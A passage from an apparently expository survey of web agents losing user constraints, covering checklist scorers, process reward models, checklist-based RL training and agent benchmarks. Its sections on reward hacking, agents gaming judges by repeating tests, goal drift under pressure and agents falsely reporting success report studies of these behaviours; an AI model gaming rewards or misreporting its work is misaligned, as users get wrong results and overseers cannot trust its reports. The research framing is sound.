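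Constraints that cover the whole task are easy to lose when the work is divided. Suppose one agent buys a projector and another buys a screen, with a joint budget of $450. If both are told to "spend less than $450", the first can spend $420 on the projector and the second $60 on the screen. Each has followed its instruction, but the total is $480.

The second agent needs to know that it has less than $30 left. It also needs the original rule, because the amount will change if the first agent switches to another projector. The table in *STRUCTUREDAGENT* is a good model for this, because its entry for Projector A includes the price and a note that the projector needs a screen under $30.

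The same system also keeps the constraints available when it divides up the plan. Whenever it prompts a model to expand one part of the tree, it includes the full task and the list of constraints along with the description of that part. If the description is only "find a screen", the model still has the size and the budget.

This doesn't help if the first agent has misinterpreted the request. In an example from the paper, an agent had to plan a drive from the home city of the team that won the Super Bowl in 1980 to that of the 1991 winner. It assumed the cities were Pittsburgh and Washington and planned a route between them. The expected answer for 1991 was the New York Giants, who play in East Rutherford, New Jersey. Washington won the championship for the 1991 season, but that game was played in January 1992.

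An agent given the instruction "find the route from Pittsburgh to Washington" could have followed it perfectly and still returned the wrong answer. In the example, a person reviewed the plan and added steps to look up both champions first. An agent taking over the work could do the same if the handover included the user's original words and marked the two cities as unconfirmed.

When a run resumes after an interruption, the website may have changed. For example, a note that the form's entry date is set to 31 January is wrong if the session has expired and the fields are empty. When collecting training data, NorthCUA saves the state of the software together with the agent's context so that a later attempt can continue from the same point. An agent on a live website usually can't restore the site's state, so it should recheck every note about the page, but it can keep the user's constraints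 as they are.

An interruption is most dangerous just after the agent has submitted something. In the expenses example, suppose the first run clicks "Save" for the parking charge and ends before the tracker responds. If the record still lists the charge as remaining, the next agent may enter it a second time. If the record lists it as finished but the save failed, the next agent will leave it out. ATMem has no status for actions that are submitted but unconfirmed, so the next agent should first check the tracker for the charge.

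## Using the checklist to choose actions

A mistaken purchase or submission can be hard to undo, so some systems consult the checklist before the agent acts. The agent proposes several actions, another model scores each one against the checklist, and the browser carries out the action with the highest score. The scoring model is a process reward model, which scores each step before the episode's outcome is known, whereas an outcome reward model scores only finished episodes.

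Kim and colleagues explain the need for step scores by comparing web tasks with mathematics. A model can write eight solutions to an equation and have an outcome reward model pick the best one. An agent can't safely book a flight this way, because it may buy eight nonrefundable tickets before the outcome reward model scores any of its attempts.

Most clicks are easier to undo than a purchase. *AgentPRM* (2025) points out that an agent that opens the wrong page can press the back button, so a single step is often not clearly right or wrong. A checklist score doesn't distinguish steps that are easy to undo from those that aren't. Clicking "Buy" may even score highest because it would complete the last item.

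*WebOperator* therefore puts off actions that could change stored data in favor of reversible ones. It treats button clicks and the Enter key as potentially destructive unless the button's label suggests something harmless, such as "search" or "back". After an action, it also checks the network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. This check comes too late to prevent a purchase, but it stops the system from trying to return to earlier pages that may no longer be valid.

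### Web-Shepherd's score

Web-Shepherd receives the request, the checklist, the page, the previous steps and one proposed action with the agent's reason for it. It writes a short assessment and labels each checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities that the model gives these labels:

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

Here L is the number of items, and the sum runs over all of them. The system samples five responses and averages their scores.

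Probabilities work better than the labels alone. With four items, the labels in one response allow only nine different scores, so two candidate actions can easily tie. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the 8B model ranked the expert's action first on 67.4% of steps when it used the labels from one response and on 86.1% when it used the probabilities from five responses.

Suppose the Brooks Camp agent has just clicked "Check Availability" at step 6, with the date set but not the group size. The table shows how two possible next actions score against the fine checklist. The probabilities are invented and are for a single response.

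| Item | Click "Add Group Members" | Stop and report no availability |
|---|---|---|
| Permit page is for Brooks Camp | 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.99 | 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.99 |
| Entry date shows 31 January | 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.97 | 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.97 |
| Group size shows 4 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.475 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Availability matches date and group | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.375 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50 |
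| Average | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The agent continues and sets the group size, but the margin is small. If the availability grid caused the scorer to overrate the last item, with a P(Yes) of 0.70 and a P(In Progress) of 0.20, the score for stopping would rise to about 0.72. Averaging lets a high score on one item make up for a missing constraint, so the agent would then stop even though the scorer had correctly given the group size only 0.10.

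### The 2025 tests

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, WebRewardBench, contains 776 steps from 220 tasks. The test at each step is to pick the expert's action out of five. The other four came from language models, and the researchers filtered out any that might also have been correct.

The paper says that checklists improved "trajectory accuracy across all baselines", meaning general models prompted to act as scorers. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the scorer ranks the expert's action first at every step. The paper's results don't support this claim. Each model has eight comparisons, covering four sets of tasks, each with and without screenshots.

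| Prompted scorer | Rose with a checklist | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 2 | 5 | 1 |

For GPT-4o-mini without a checklist on one set, this count uses the appendix's trajectory accuracy of 0.0%. The main table gives 13.5%, apparently a misprint, since the appendix lists that figure as step accuracy.

Trajectory accuracy is also a strict measure to use on small samples. Qwen's only fall, from 5.0% to 0.0%, came from two tasks out of 40. Mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit (1 for ranking the expert's action first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on), rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Checklists helped the prompted models rank actions, but seldom by enough to get a whole task right.

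The researchers then had agents use the scores to choose actions on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. At each step, the system sampled 20 responses from the acting model, kept the five most frequent actions and carried out the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. All the scorers in it used a checklist.

| Acting model | No scorer | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd 3B | Web-Shepherd 8B |
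|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.64 | 24.24 | 32.12 | 34.55 |
| GPT-4o | 31.52 | 26.67 | 36.97 | 39.39 |

With the 8B scorer, GPT-4o-mini completed 18 more tasks and GPT-4o completed 13 more. The gain can't come from considering several actions alone, because the prompted scorer also chose among five and barely helped. Without a checklist, the prompted scorer did worse, lowering GPT-4o-mini's success rate to 15.75%.

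GPT-4o completed eight fewer tasks with the prompted scorer than without it, perhaps because a weaker model's scores were overriding a stronger model's choices. Even Web-Shepherd didn't help on every site. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the 8B version lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 56.25% to 46.88%, or by three tasks.

Kim and colleagues also gave the agent the scorer's written comments so that it could revise its action whenever the score dropped. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate only to 27.88%, a smaller gain than from choosing among five candidates.

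These results show that a small trained scorer could help weak agents in 2025. The acting models are now several generations old, so the results don't establish how much a scorer would help a current agent.

### Where Web-Shepherd's scores went wrong

Kim and colleagues found that scores rose steadily in the 30 successful runs they examined and stayed fairly flat in the 30 failed ones. An agent could treat a flat score as a sign that it is stuck, but its score might also change little while it reads through many pages of search results before finding the right item.

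Besides inventing checklist items, Web-Shepherd often predicted the effects of an action incorrectly. In one run, the agent needed to scroll to find a save button, but Web-Shepherd scored the scroll too low and the agent clicked something else. A scroll completes no checklist item by itself, so its score has to depend on a prediction of what it will reveal. Opening a bag's product page to check the seller is similarly hard to score, because the step is useful even if the seller turns out to be wrong.

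The remaining common error was misreading the page. Agents often overlooked the effect of an earlier action, so they repeated the action.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) helps the scorer anticipate results by giving it a prediction of the page that each action would produce. Scorers trained with these predictions ranked actions more accurately than scorers that saw only the actions. The prediction would help with the scroll only if it included the save button.

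### WebArbiter and a harder benchmark

Web-Shepherd's accuracy fell sharply on a broader test. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,150 steps from four sources, each step again with one correct action and four rejected ones. The sources include AssistantBench, which covers the open web but contributes only 30 steps, and WorkArena, which covers business software. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each scorer preferred the correct action to all four others.

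| Scorer | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 50.9 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

Web-Shepherd did well only on Mind2Web, whose websites supplied its training data. It had scored above 94% on WebArena in Kim and colleagues' test, but that test used 69 steps, while this one used 201. The rejected actions in this test may also be harder to tell apart from the correct one, since some came from stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

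WebArbiter compares two actions at a time. Instead of using a fixed checklist, it writes criteria that suit the request and the current page, then names the better action. This can help, as in a GitLab task where the agent had to find a particular merge request (a proposed code change) and reply to a comment on it. According to Zhang, Tang and colleagues, a checklist scorer tends to favor opening any merge request on the page, because that looks like progress. WebArbiter chose a search for the right one instead. A checklist item that named the merge request might also have prevented the error, so the case is evidence against vague items more than against checklists in general.

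WebArbiter also did better on WebArena-lite. Its success rate was 40.52% with GPT-4o-mini acting and 47.01% with GPT-4o, compared with 34.34% and 40.65% for Web-Shepherd when the five sites count equally. The comparison isn't exact. Zhang, Tang and colleagues took Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper and, judging by the percentages, ran WebArbiter on only about 155 of the 165 tasks. WebArbiter still completed six or seven more tasks in total.

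Their experiment did not reproduce the harm from a prompted GPT-4o-mini scorer. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate rose slightly, from 31.90% to 33.03%. The earlier drop may have depended on how the scorer compared the actions, or partly on chance.

WebArbiter also makes mistakes. In one case, it rated hovering over a to-do link above clicking it, on the grounds that hovering was safer, although hovering did nothing. In another, the agent's explanation described clicking "Set status", but its action gave the number of a different element. WebArbiter approved the action because the explanation fit the task. It might also approve a click on 30 January if the agent's explanation named 31 January.

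### Training agents on checklist rewards

A scorer can also help train an agent through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behavior more likely. Kim and colleagues left this for future work, as did Zhang, Tang and colleagues, but other groups have tried rewards based on checklists or subgoals.

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model that calls software tools during conversations with users. For each turn of a conversation, GPT-5 wrote yes-or-no checklist questions, along with the evidence for each and any items that had to come first. A smaller model judged the answers during training. The table compares this method with training the model to imitate the same conversations.

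| Benchmark | Imitation | Checklist rewards |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.36 | 26.76 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 26.75 | 36.50 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.32 | 68.20 |

When each step received its own reward, the model learned fastest at first, but then its performance collapsed. One combined reward for the whole conversation gave slower, steadier improvement. Zhang, Song and colleagues think the judge's errors do more damage when they affect every step, so they recommend detailed checklist items but infrequent rewards.

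*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to web agents. Its method, MiRA, rewards the agent for reaching subgoals as well as for completing the task. MiRA raised the success rate of the open model Gemma3-12B on WebArena-Lite from 6.4% to 43.0%. An earlier reinforcement learning method, WebRL, reached 38.4%, so the subgoals probably account for only part of that increase.

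A subgoal reward can distract an agent if collecting it becomes easier than finishing the task. One remedy is to reward changes in progress:

r̃ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward, Φ measures progress in a state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. If an action undoes progress, the agent loses reward. In theory, this addition leaves the best strategy unchanged as long as Φ depends only on the state. But Wang, Gooding and colleagues say their method relaxes the strict conditions, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover it.

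CM2's formula gives a reward when a checklist item is first satisfied and doesn't deduct it if a later action undoes the item. If changing the date on a booking form clears the group size, an agent trained this way could keep its reward for entering a group of four, even though the form no longer shows it.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) avoids this by calculating progress from the records of artificial websites. If the stored group size disappears, progress and the reward both fall. The agent also can't earn credit by making a page look right to a judge. Developers can't use this method on most live sites, because they can't read those sites' databases.

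### Satisfying the scorer instead of the user

Agents can learn to satisfy a scorer without satisfying the user, which is called reward hacking. The clearest measurements come from models that answer medical and science questions, not from web agents. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on checklist-like rubrics and counted how often three stronger models all rejected a criterion that the training scorer had newly accepted.

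| Training scorer | Subject | Newly accepted criteria that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In 36% of the wrongly accepted cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A coarse web checklist item such as "Search filters are applied" can lead to the same mistake.

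Even with the stronger scorer, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, a web agent gets no credit for obeying a constraint that its checklist leaves out.

How a system combines the items into a score also matters. An agent that satisfies three of four equally weighted items scores 0.75, even if the one it misses is the group size. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can learn to satisfy easy items instead of a critical one. A system can instead group criteria and give credit only if all the criteria in a group hold. The Brooks Camp agent would then earn nothing for availability until both the date and the group size were right.

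Agents can also exploit rewards for how they work. In an example from *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent that earns credit for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work can mislead the judge by running the same test several times. The system therefore uses ordinary code to penalize patterns such as repeated commands. It never rewards an agent for avoiding these patterns, so the agent can't earn points that way.

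The evidence is less direct for agents that use tools or browsers. CM2's model improved on separate benchmarks, so it had learned more than how to get high scores from its judge, but the benchmark results don't measure how many checklist items the judge wrongly accepted. A test like the one in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) could measure this. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge rescores the responses that the training judge scored, and the researchers track the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. For a web agent, the stronger check could be to compare each constraint with the site's records.

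## How constraints are lost during an episode

An agent can lose a constraint even when every prompt includes the user's request, a checklist and notes. The table lists six ways this can happen, with hypothetical examples. The last column describes the evidence in the episode's log, which records the pages and the model's reasoning and actions.

| What happens | Example | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
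| The agent never applies the constraint | It checks availability without setting the group size | No action enters the value, so the field keeps its default |
| The agent applies a wrong value | It enters 30 January instead of 31 January | The value entered differs from the one requested |
| The site changes the value | Changing the date clears the group size | The right value disappears although the agent didn't touch that field |
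| A subgoal replaces the constraint | The agent starts looking for any free campground | The model's reasoning stops mentioning the date or the group size |
| An earlier pattern overrides it | After three searches for two people, the agent enters "2" in a fourth search meant for four | The wrong value matches the agent's own earlier actions |
| An old procedure overrides it | A saved routine adds up the cheapest items and ignores a bundle discount | The steps match the routine even where it doesn't fit the task |

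A program can detect the first three by comparing the requested values with the form at every step, if the log includes the form's contents. The others are harder to tell apart. An agent that enters a group size of two may be copying its earlier searches, following a saved routine or misreading the request. To find out which, a developer could rerun the step without the earlier searches or the routine. The log should also include the full prompt, so that the developer can tell whether a summary dropped a constraint or the model ignored it.

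### Missed filters on Online-Mind2Web

In 2025, Xue and colleagues sorted Operator's errors on Online-Mind2Web by hand. In 57.7% of them, the agent used the wrong filter or sort order, or omitted one that the task required. Another 19.6% were navigation errors, in which the agent strayed from the route the task called for. The rest included cases where the agent filled in a form but never submitted it.

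Operator often missed constraints on numbers and times. In one task, it had to find United or American flights from London to New York arriving between 8 and 11 p.m. It failed to set FlightAware's arrival-time slider correctly. The agent may have remembered the times, in which case a better memory wouldn't have helped. It needed to read the slider's value back and try again.

Weaker agents sometimes reported that they had met a constraint they never applied. Browser Use, an open-source agent, had to find the most recent health and safety jobs that matched certain criteria. It never sorted the results by date but still described the job it found as the most recent.

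These shares describe one agent from early 2025, on a benchmark where many tasks call for filters. They also combine filters the agent never applied with filters it set wrongly. A checklist could remind an agent of a missing filter but would help less with a slider the agent can't operate.

### Current agents on altered websites

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice on seven websites they hosted themselves, once normally and once with a fault or complication that a competent user could work around. Each task kept the same instruction and test for success in both runs, and a program scored each run from the site's stored data.

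Each complication mainly tests one ability. State tracking means knowing which parts of the task are done and which remain. Verification means checking that an action had the intended effect. The table shows how many percentage points altering the site lowered the pass rate. People attempted 140 of the tasks, each twice.

| Agent or person | All tasks | State tracking | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
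| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.6 | 13.1 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 13.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 14.3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.9 | 8.3 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9 | 19.0 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| People, first attempt | 10.0 | 18.2 | 10.0 |
| People, second attempt | 5.7 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

The agents lost about 14 points on average in state tracking and 33 in verification, which suggests that losing track of progress is a smaller problem for them than trusting misleading sites. People lost as many points as the agents in state tracking on their first attempt, but this figure comes from only about 22 tasks. The comparison between abilities is rough, because different tasks test each one and recovering from a complication can take more than one ability. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, so newer agents may do better.

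In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for these six agents, the agent declared that it had finished although a required change was missing. In another 18%, it made every required change and usually failed because it also changed something outside the scope of the request. For example, an agent asked to mark five unread invoice emails as read fails if it also marks a sixth, unrelated email. In most of the remaining 7%, the agent repeated the same action.

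The classification gives little information about when the agent lost a constraint, because a program assigned the labels based on the agent's final action, the failed checks and words such as "saved" or "done" in the agent's last reasoning. An agent that never entered the group size could get the same label as one that entered it and then relied on a false confirmation.

### When the site drops or changes a value

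The documentation for *PrimBench* describes how a website can undo a correct action. The benchmark is almost certainly an earlier version of the one above, since it has the same 519 tasks and tests the same seven abilities. Its faults call for different checks:

| Fault | How an agent could notice it |
|---|---|
| A menu or date picker selects the option next to the one the agent chose | Read the field after choosing |
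| The form changes one field when the agent submits it | Open the saved record, because the form looked right before submission |
| The site shows "Saved" but stores nothing | Reload the item and look for the change |
| The site returns an old version of the page after a change | Wait, reload and compare again |

Avenir-Web's check of typed text works like the first of these. It would miss one of the faults in *PrimBench*, in which the site moves a date back by one day on submission.

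False confirmations were especially damaging in the tests by Yin and colleagues. They affected 504 of the 3,114 runs on altered sites, and agents failed 70% of those runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro requested a return on a shopping site, received a false confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5. It never checked the order's status, which would have shown that the return hadn't gone through.

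Most of the state-tracking complications change information rather than actions. The site may spread the details of a task across several messages, shuffle a list, or add a newer message that contradicts an older one. An agent that had correctly copied a value from the older message into its notes would then be working from an outdated constraint.

The researchers added these faults deliberately, so the results show how agents respond to them but not how often they occur. On a site that rarely loses data, false confirmations would cause far fewer than one failure in ten.

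### Losing the place among similar items

An agent processing a list can lose a constraint one item at a time. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* attributes the errors of an agent with plain notes mainly to repeated operations, missed operations and forgotten constraints. In a log, a repeated operation appears as a second action on a finished item, a missed operation as an eligible item with no action, and a forgotten constraint as an action on an item that the request excludes.

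The paper's phone benchmark, DataScope, tests this by mixing the right entries with others of the same type. It has 32 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty, and the number of wrong entries for each right one rises from 1.39 at the easiest level to 3.22 at the hardest. An agent that used GPT-5.2 for planning completed six of the 32 tasks at the easiest level, two at the middle level and one at the hardest. Its score for acting on the right data and nothing else fell from 38.4 to 13.2. The harder levels also have more entries to process, so wrong entries explain only part of the decline.

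For a smaller agent, MAI-UI-8B, the paper sorts the DataScope failures by how each episode went wrong:

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent got stuck in a loop | 40.9% |
| It stopped although the task was unfinished | 21.9% |
| It reached the step limit | 21.4% |
| Other errors | 15.8% |

In one of the loops, the agent had to text two phone numbers and every starred contact. It added the first number, then kept trying to add the second. At step 60 it still hadn't confirmed that number or started on the starred contacts. The paper attributes this to the agent having no record of which recipients it had added. But the screen didn't clearly show whether the second number had been added, so a record would have helped only if the agent had found a way to check.

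### When a subgoal takes over

An agent working on a long task may focus on its latest subgoal and neglect the original request. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) call this context drift in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*. Drawing on earlier work, they describe the most recent instructions as gradually displacing the original goal. They argue that an agent resists drift better if it has to follow a plan.

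One experiment compared two agents on the 812 tasks in WebArena, both using GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote a complete plan before its first action and was shown the plan again at every step, while the other chose one step at a time. The planning agent succeeded on 36.29% of the tasks and the other agent on 38.41%. The planning agent also carried out fewer of the steps that a person had taken on the same tasks, 58% compared with 82%.

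The experiment doesn't show whether the plan reduced drift, because none of the paper's five new measures tests whether an agent kept to its original goal. The success rates are also doubtful, because overall rates above 36% are inconsistent with the paper's rates for each of the five kinds of site, which are all below 13%.

Like a checklist, a repeated plan helps an agent remember only the constraints it includes. If the plan's steps describe only clicks, repeating it might even draw the agent's attention away from a constraint such as a price limit.

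### Competing goals in a trading simulation

The most detailed experiments on drift used a simulated investment fund. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told an agent to manage the fund's shares with one goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails arguing for a competing goal, such as maximizing profit, but no direct order to switch. Each step covered three months of trading.

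The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when it was not under pressure, and φ_e is the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. An increase counts as zero drift.

All four models drifted after 30 steps of pressure. Those told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal". A web agent's prompt could stress a constraint similarly.

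In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary goal and then had to return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases across 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of history. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling the shares left over from the temporary goal than at choosing new ones.

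To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and the models mostly drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. They concluded that agents copy patterns from their own history, and that these patterns matter more than the distance from the original instruction.

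The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. The test is also weak because an agent that copied the random text would make no valid trades and get the highest drift score without adopting the competing goal. The result shows that agents may copy meaningless replies, which isn't quite the same as copying a wrong decision.

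### Inheriting drift from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the agent's holdings at each step:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (amount in line with the goal − amount against it) / total budget

A score of 0 means the agent invested everything in line with its goal, 0.5 means an even split, and 1 means it invested everything against its goal. Unlike the earlier measure, this one can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

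On their own, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and usually made the drift worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on generally identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

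The test with a temporary goal was harder. After GPT-4o-mini had pursued that goal for 32 steps and then continued for another ten, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten steps. The other models generally invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only when told explicitly that the budget included shares it already held. Drift also varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to prioritize the sickest, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift.

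Another test changed the goal in the system prompt partway through, without sending the agent a message. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. A web user who changed the date of a booking would normally say so in a new message, so an agent would have a better chance of noticing.

### What carries over to web tasks

The finding about old shares probably has the closest parallel on the web. An agent that starts a second search may enter the new price limit correctly but leave the first search's color filter on. Removing that filter means undoing an earlier action, which the trading agents were also bad at. A checklist with an item for each requested value would miss the leftover filter, but an item such as "Only the requested filters are active" would cover it.

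A constraint can also be lost when one agent hands a task to another. If a cheaper model has run several searches for two people and a stronger one takes over, the stronger model may keep searching for two even though the user asked for four. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the history that agents pass to one another. A system could also give the second agent the original request and the current page without the first agent's reasoning. The second agent would have fewer wrong decisions to copy, but it might repeat work.

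Other features of the experiments don't transfer well to web agents. A booking site doesn't usually present 30 steps of arguments against the user's goal, although a shop may promote more expensive products. The trading agents chose between two opposing goals, while a web agent has to satisfy several compatible constraints. The trading agents also worked with a long history of their own actions. An agent like Avenir-Web sees only its last few steps and a summary, so it has fewer past actions to copy but depends more on the summary. None of these experiments used a browser, so they can't show how common this kind of drift is on the web.

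### Old procedures and changed tasks

Some agents save a successful procedure and reuse it on later tasks. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) tested whether such a procedure misleads a model when the task changes. The saved procedure came from the task of buying almonds and rice crackers as cheaply as possible. It was to search for each product, reject unsuitable results, record the lowest price and add those prices together.

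The main test changed the task or the way the model saw it in four ways, each of which could expose a different error:

| Change | Correct result | Error that would suggest interference |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants four packs of one product and three of the other | $17 | Adding one pack of each, for $5 |
| A full table of products replaces search results, or the reverse | $5.10 | Asking for an unnecessary search |
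| Two particular products get a $5 discount together | $7 | Choosing the cheapest of each, for $8 |
| The model has to work out which products share a discount | $7 | Choosing the cheapest of each, for $8 |

None of these errors appeared in 32 runs with the small open model Qwen3 8B. But eight of the runs had no saved procedure, and another six used control tasks on which the procedure gives the right answer, so at most 18 could have shown interference. The model also ran only once for each combination of task and procedure.

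An earlier pilot produced one suspicious result. The correct answer to one task was $20.00, but the model answered $36.80 when it had either the original procedure or a version adapted for tables. Without a procedure, it answered correctly. In both failures it chose a more expensive kind of almond, though the procedure contained no instruction to do so. Follow-up tests found no recurring pattern, so the cause remains unknown.

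In the main test, the model received all the prices and discounts in a short prompt, which makes an outdated saved procedure easy to override. On a live site, a discount might appear only on a product page, and an agent following the saved procedure might never open that page. Cao proposes a next test in which the evidence is harder to reach.

### Making constraints explicit parameters

Replacing clicks with functions that take the constraints as inputs can prevent some of these losses. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which is also the source of the earlier example of a shopping agent that exceeded its budget, calls such functions "web verbs". One web verb takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route from Google Maps. The clicks still happen, but ordinary code carries them out.

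At step 6 of the published Brooks Camp run, the agent checked availability before choosing a group size. It couldn't have done this with a site function such as `check_availability(place, date, group_size)` if all three inputs were required. The log would also show the three values in one line.

A second case study from Jiang and colleagues shows how an agent clicking through a browser can lose a constraint on the result. The user wanted museums and hotels in Anchorage, with the hotels ranked by total distance to all the selected museums. The browser agent never added up those distances. When it had the functions, the agent wrote a short program that looked up the distance from every hotel to every museum, added them up for each hotel and sorted the hotels by total.

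The researchers wrote functions for more than ten websites and report success on all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tested. This shows that the approach can work when suitable functions exist, but the same team built the functions and ran the tests.

Functions also wouldn't prevent every kind of loss. If `group_size` were optional and defaulted to one, an agent could leave it out as easily as it can skip a field. The function would also accept Operator's mistake, because 2001 to 2012 is as valid a range as 2004 to 2012. Jiang and colleagues suggest attaching conditions for software to check before and after each call. A check after the call could compare the values in the site's response with the ones the agent sent. This would catch a date that the site had changed but, like Avenir-Web's check of typed text, would miss one that the agent had misread.

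## Stopping too early

An agent can make three kinds of error when it ends an episode. It can take the final action on the wrong item, report success when the site's state is wrong, or give up on a task it could have finished.

The table shows each error for a Brooks Camp run that ends just after step 6, when the agent has set the date but not the group size. The first row assumes the user asked for a booking, because checking availability changes nothing on the site.

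| Error | What the agent does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Final action on the wrong item | Books a permit for the default group size | A booking for the wrong number of people |
| False report of success | Reports the availability shown and ends with status "success" | An answer that ignores the group size |
| Giving up | Ends with status "failure", three steps short of setting the group size | An unfinished task and a message admitting it |

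An agent that books the wrong permit will usually report success too, so one episode can contain two of these errors. They need checks at different times. The check for the wrong item has to run before the agent clicks "Book", because the booking may be nonrefundable. Detecting a false report means finding out whether the site stored the booking, so that check has to run afterwards.

Giving up is sometimes right, as when Avenir-Web reaches a login form. It also does less harm than falsely reporting success, because the user knows that the task still needs attention.

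### Choosing the wrong item on WebStep

Chung and colleagues built WebStep, a benchmark of ten websites with 180 tasks each, 1,800 in total. The sites cover mail, calendars, team chat, shopping, food delivery, accommodation, housing, jobs, code repositories and programming questions. A program generates each instruction together with the items on the site, so that exactly one item satisfies every constraint, even when decoys closely resemble it.

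The program's hidden record of each run combines several clicks and keystrokes into one action, such as searching or opening a product. Because the program also draws the pages from this record, researchers don't have to work out what happened from screenshots.

Chung and colleagues use the record to separate finding the right item from acting on it. Exploration succeeds in a run if the last item the agent opened before its first final action was the right one. Execution is the share of those runs that went on to succeed. All figures in the table are percentages.

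| Agent | Overall success | Exploration | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 |
| OpenAI's agent, with GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| Anthropic's agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 |

The weaker agents lost most of their points in exploration. As the number of decoys rose from one to three, exploration success fell from 64.1% to 32.8% for Fara, but only from 98.7% to 89.8% for Anthropic's agent.

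In their overall scores, Chung and colleagues count a run as a success if the agent reached the right item and had enough information to act, even if it never took the final action. In one run, Fara had to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool. It found the condo and reached the "Confirm and pay" page, then stopped because it was trained not to enter payment details. Counting this run as a success is reasonable, but under the same rule, a run also succeeds if the agent simply forgot the last click.

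### The last state two runs share

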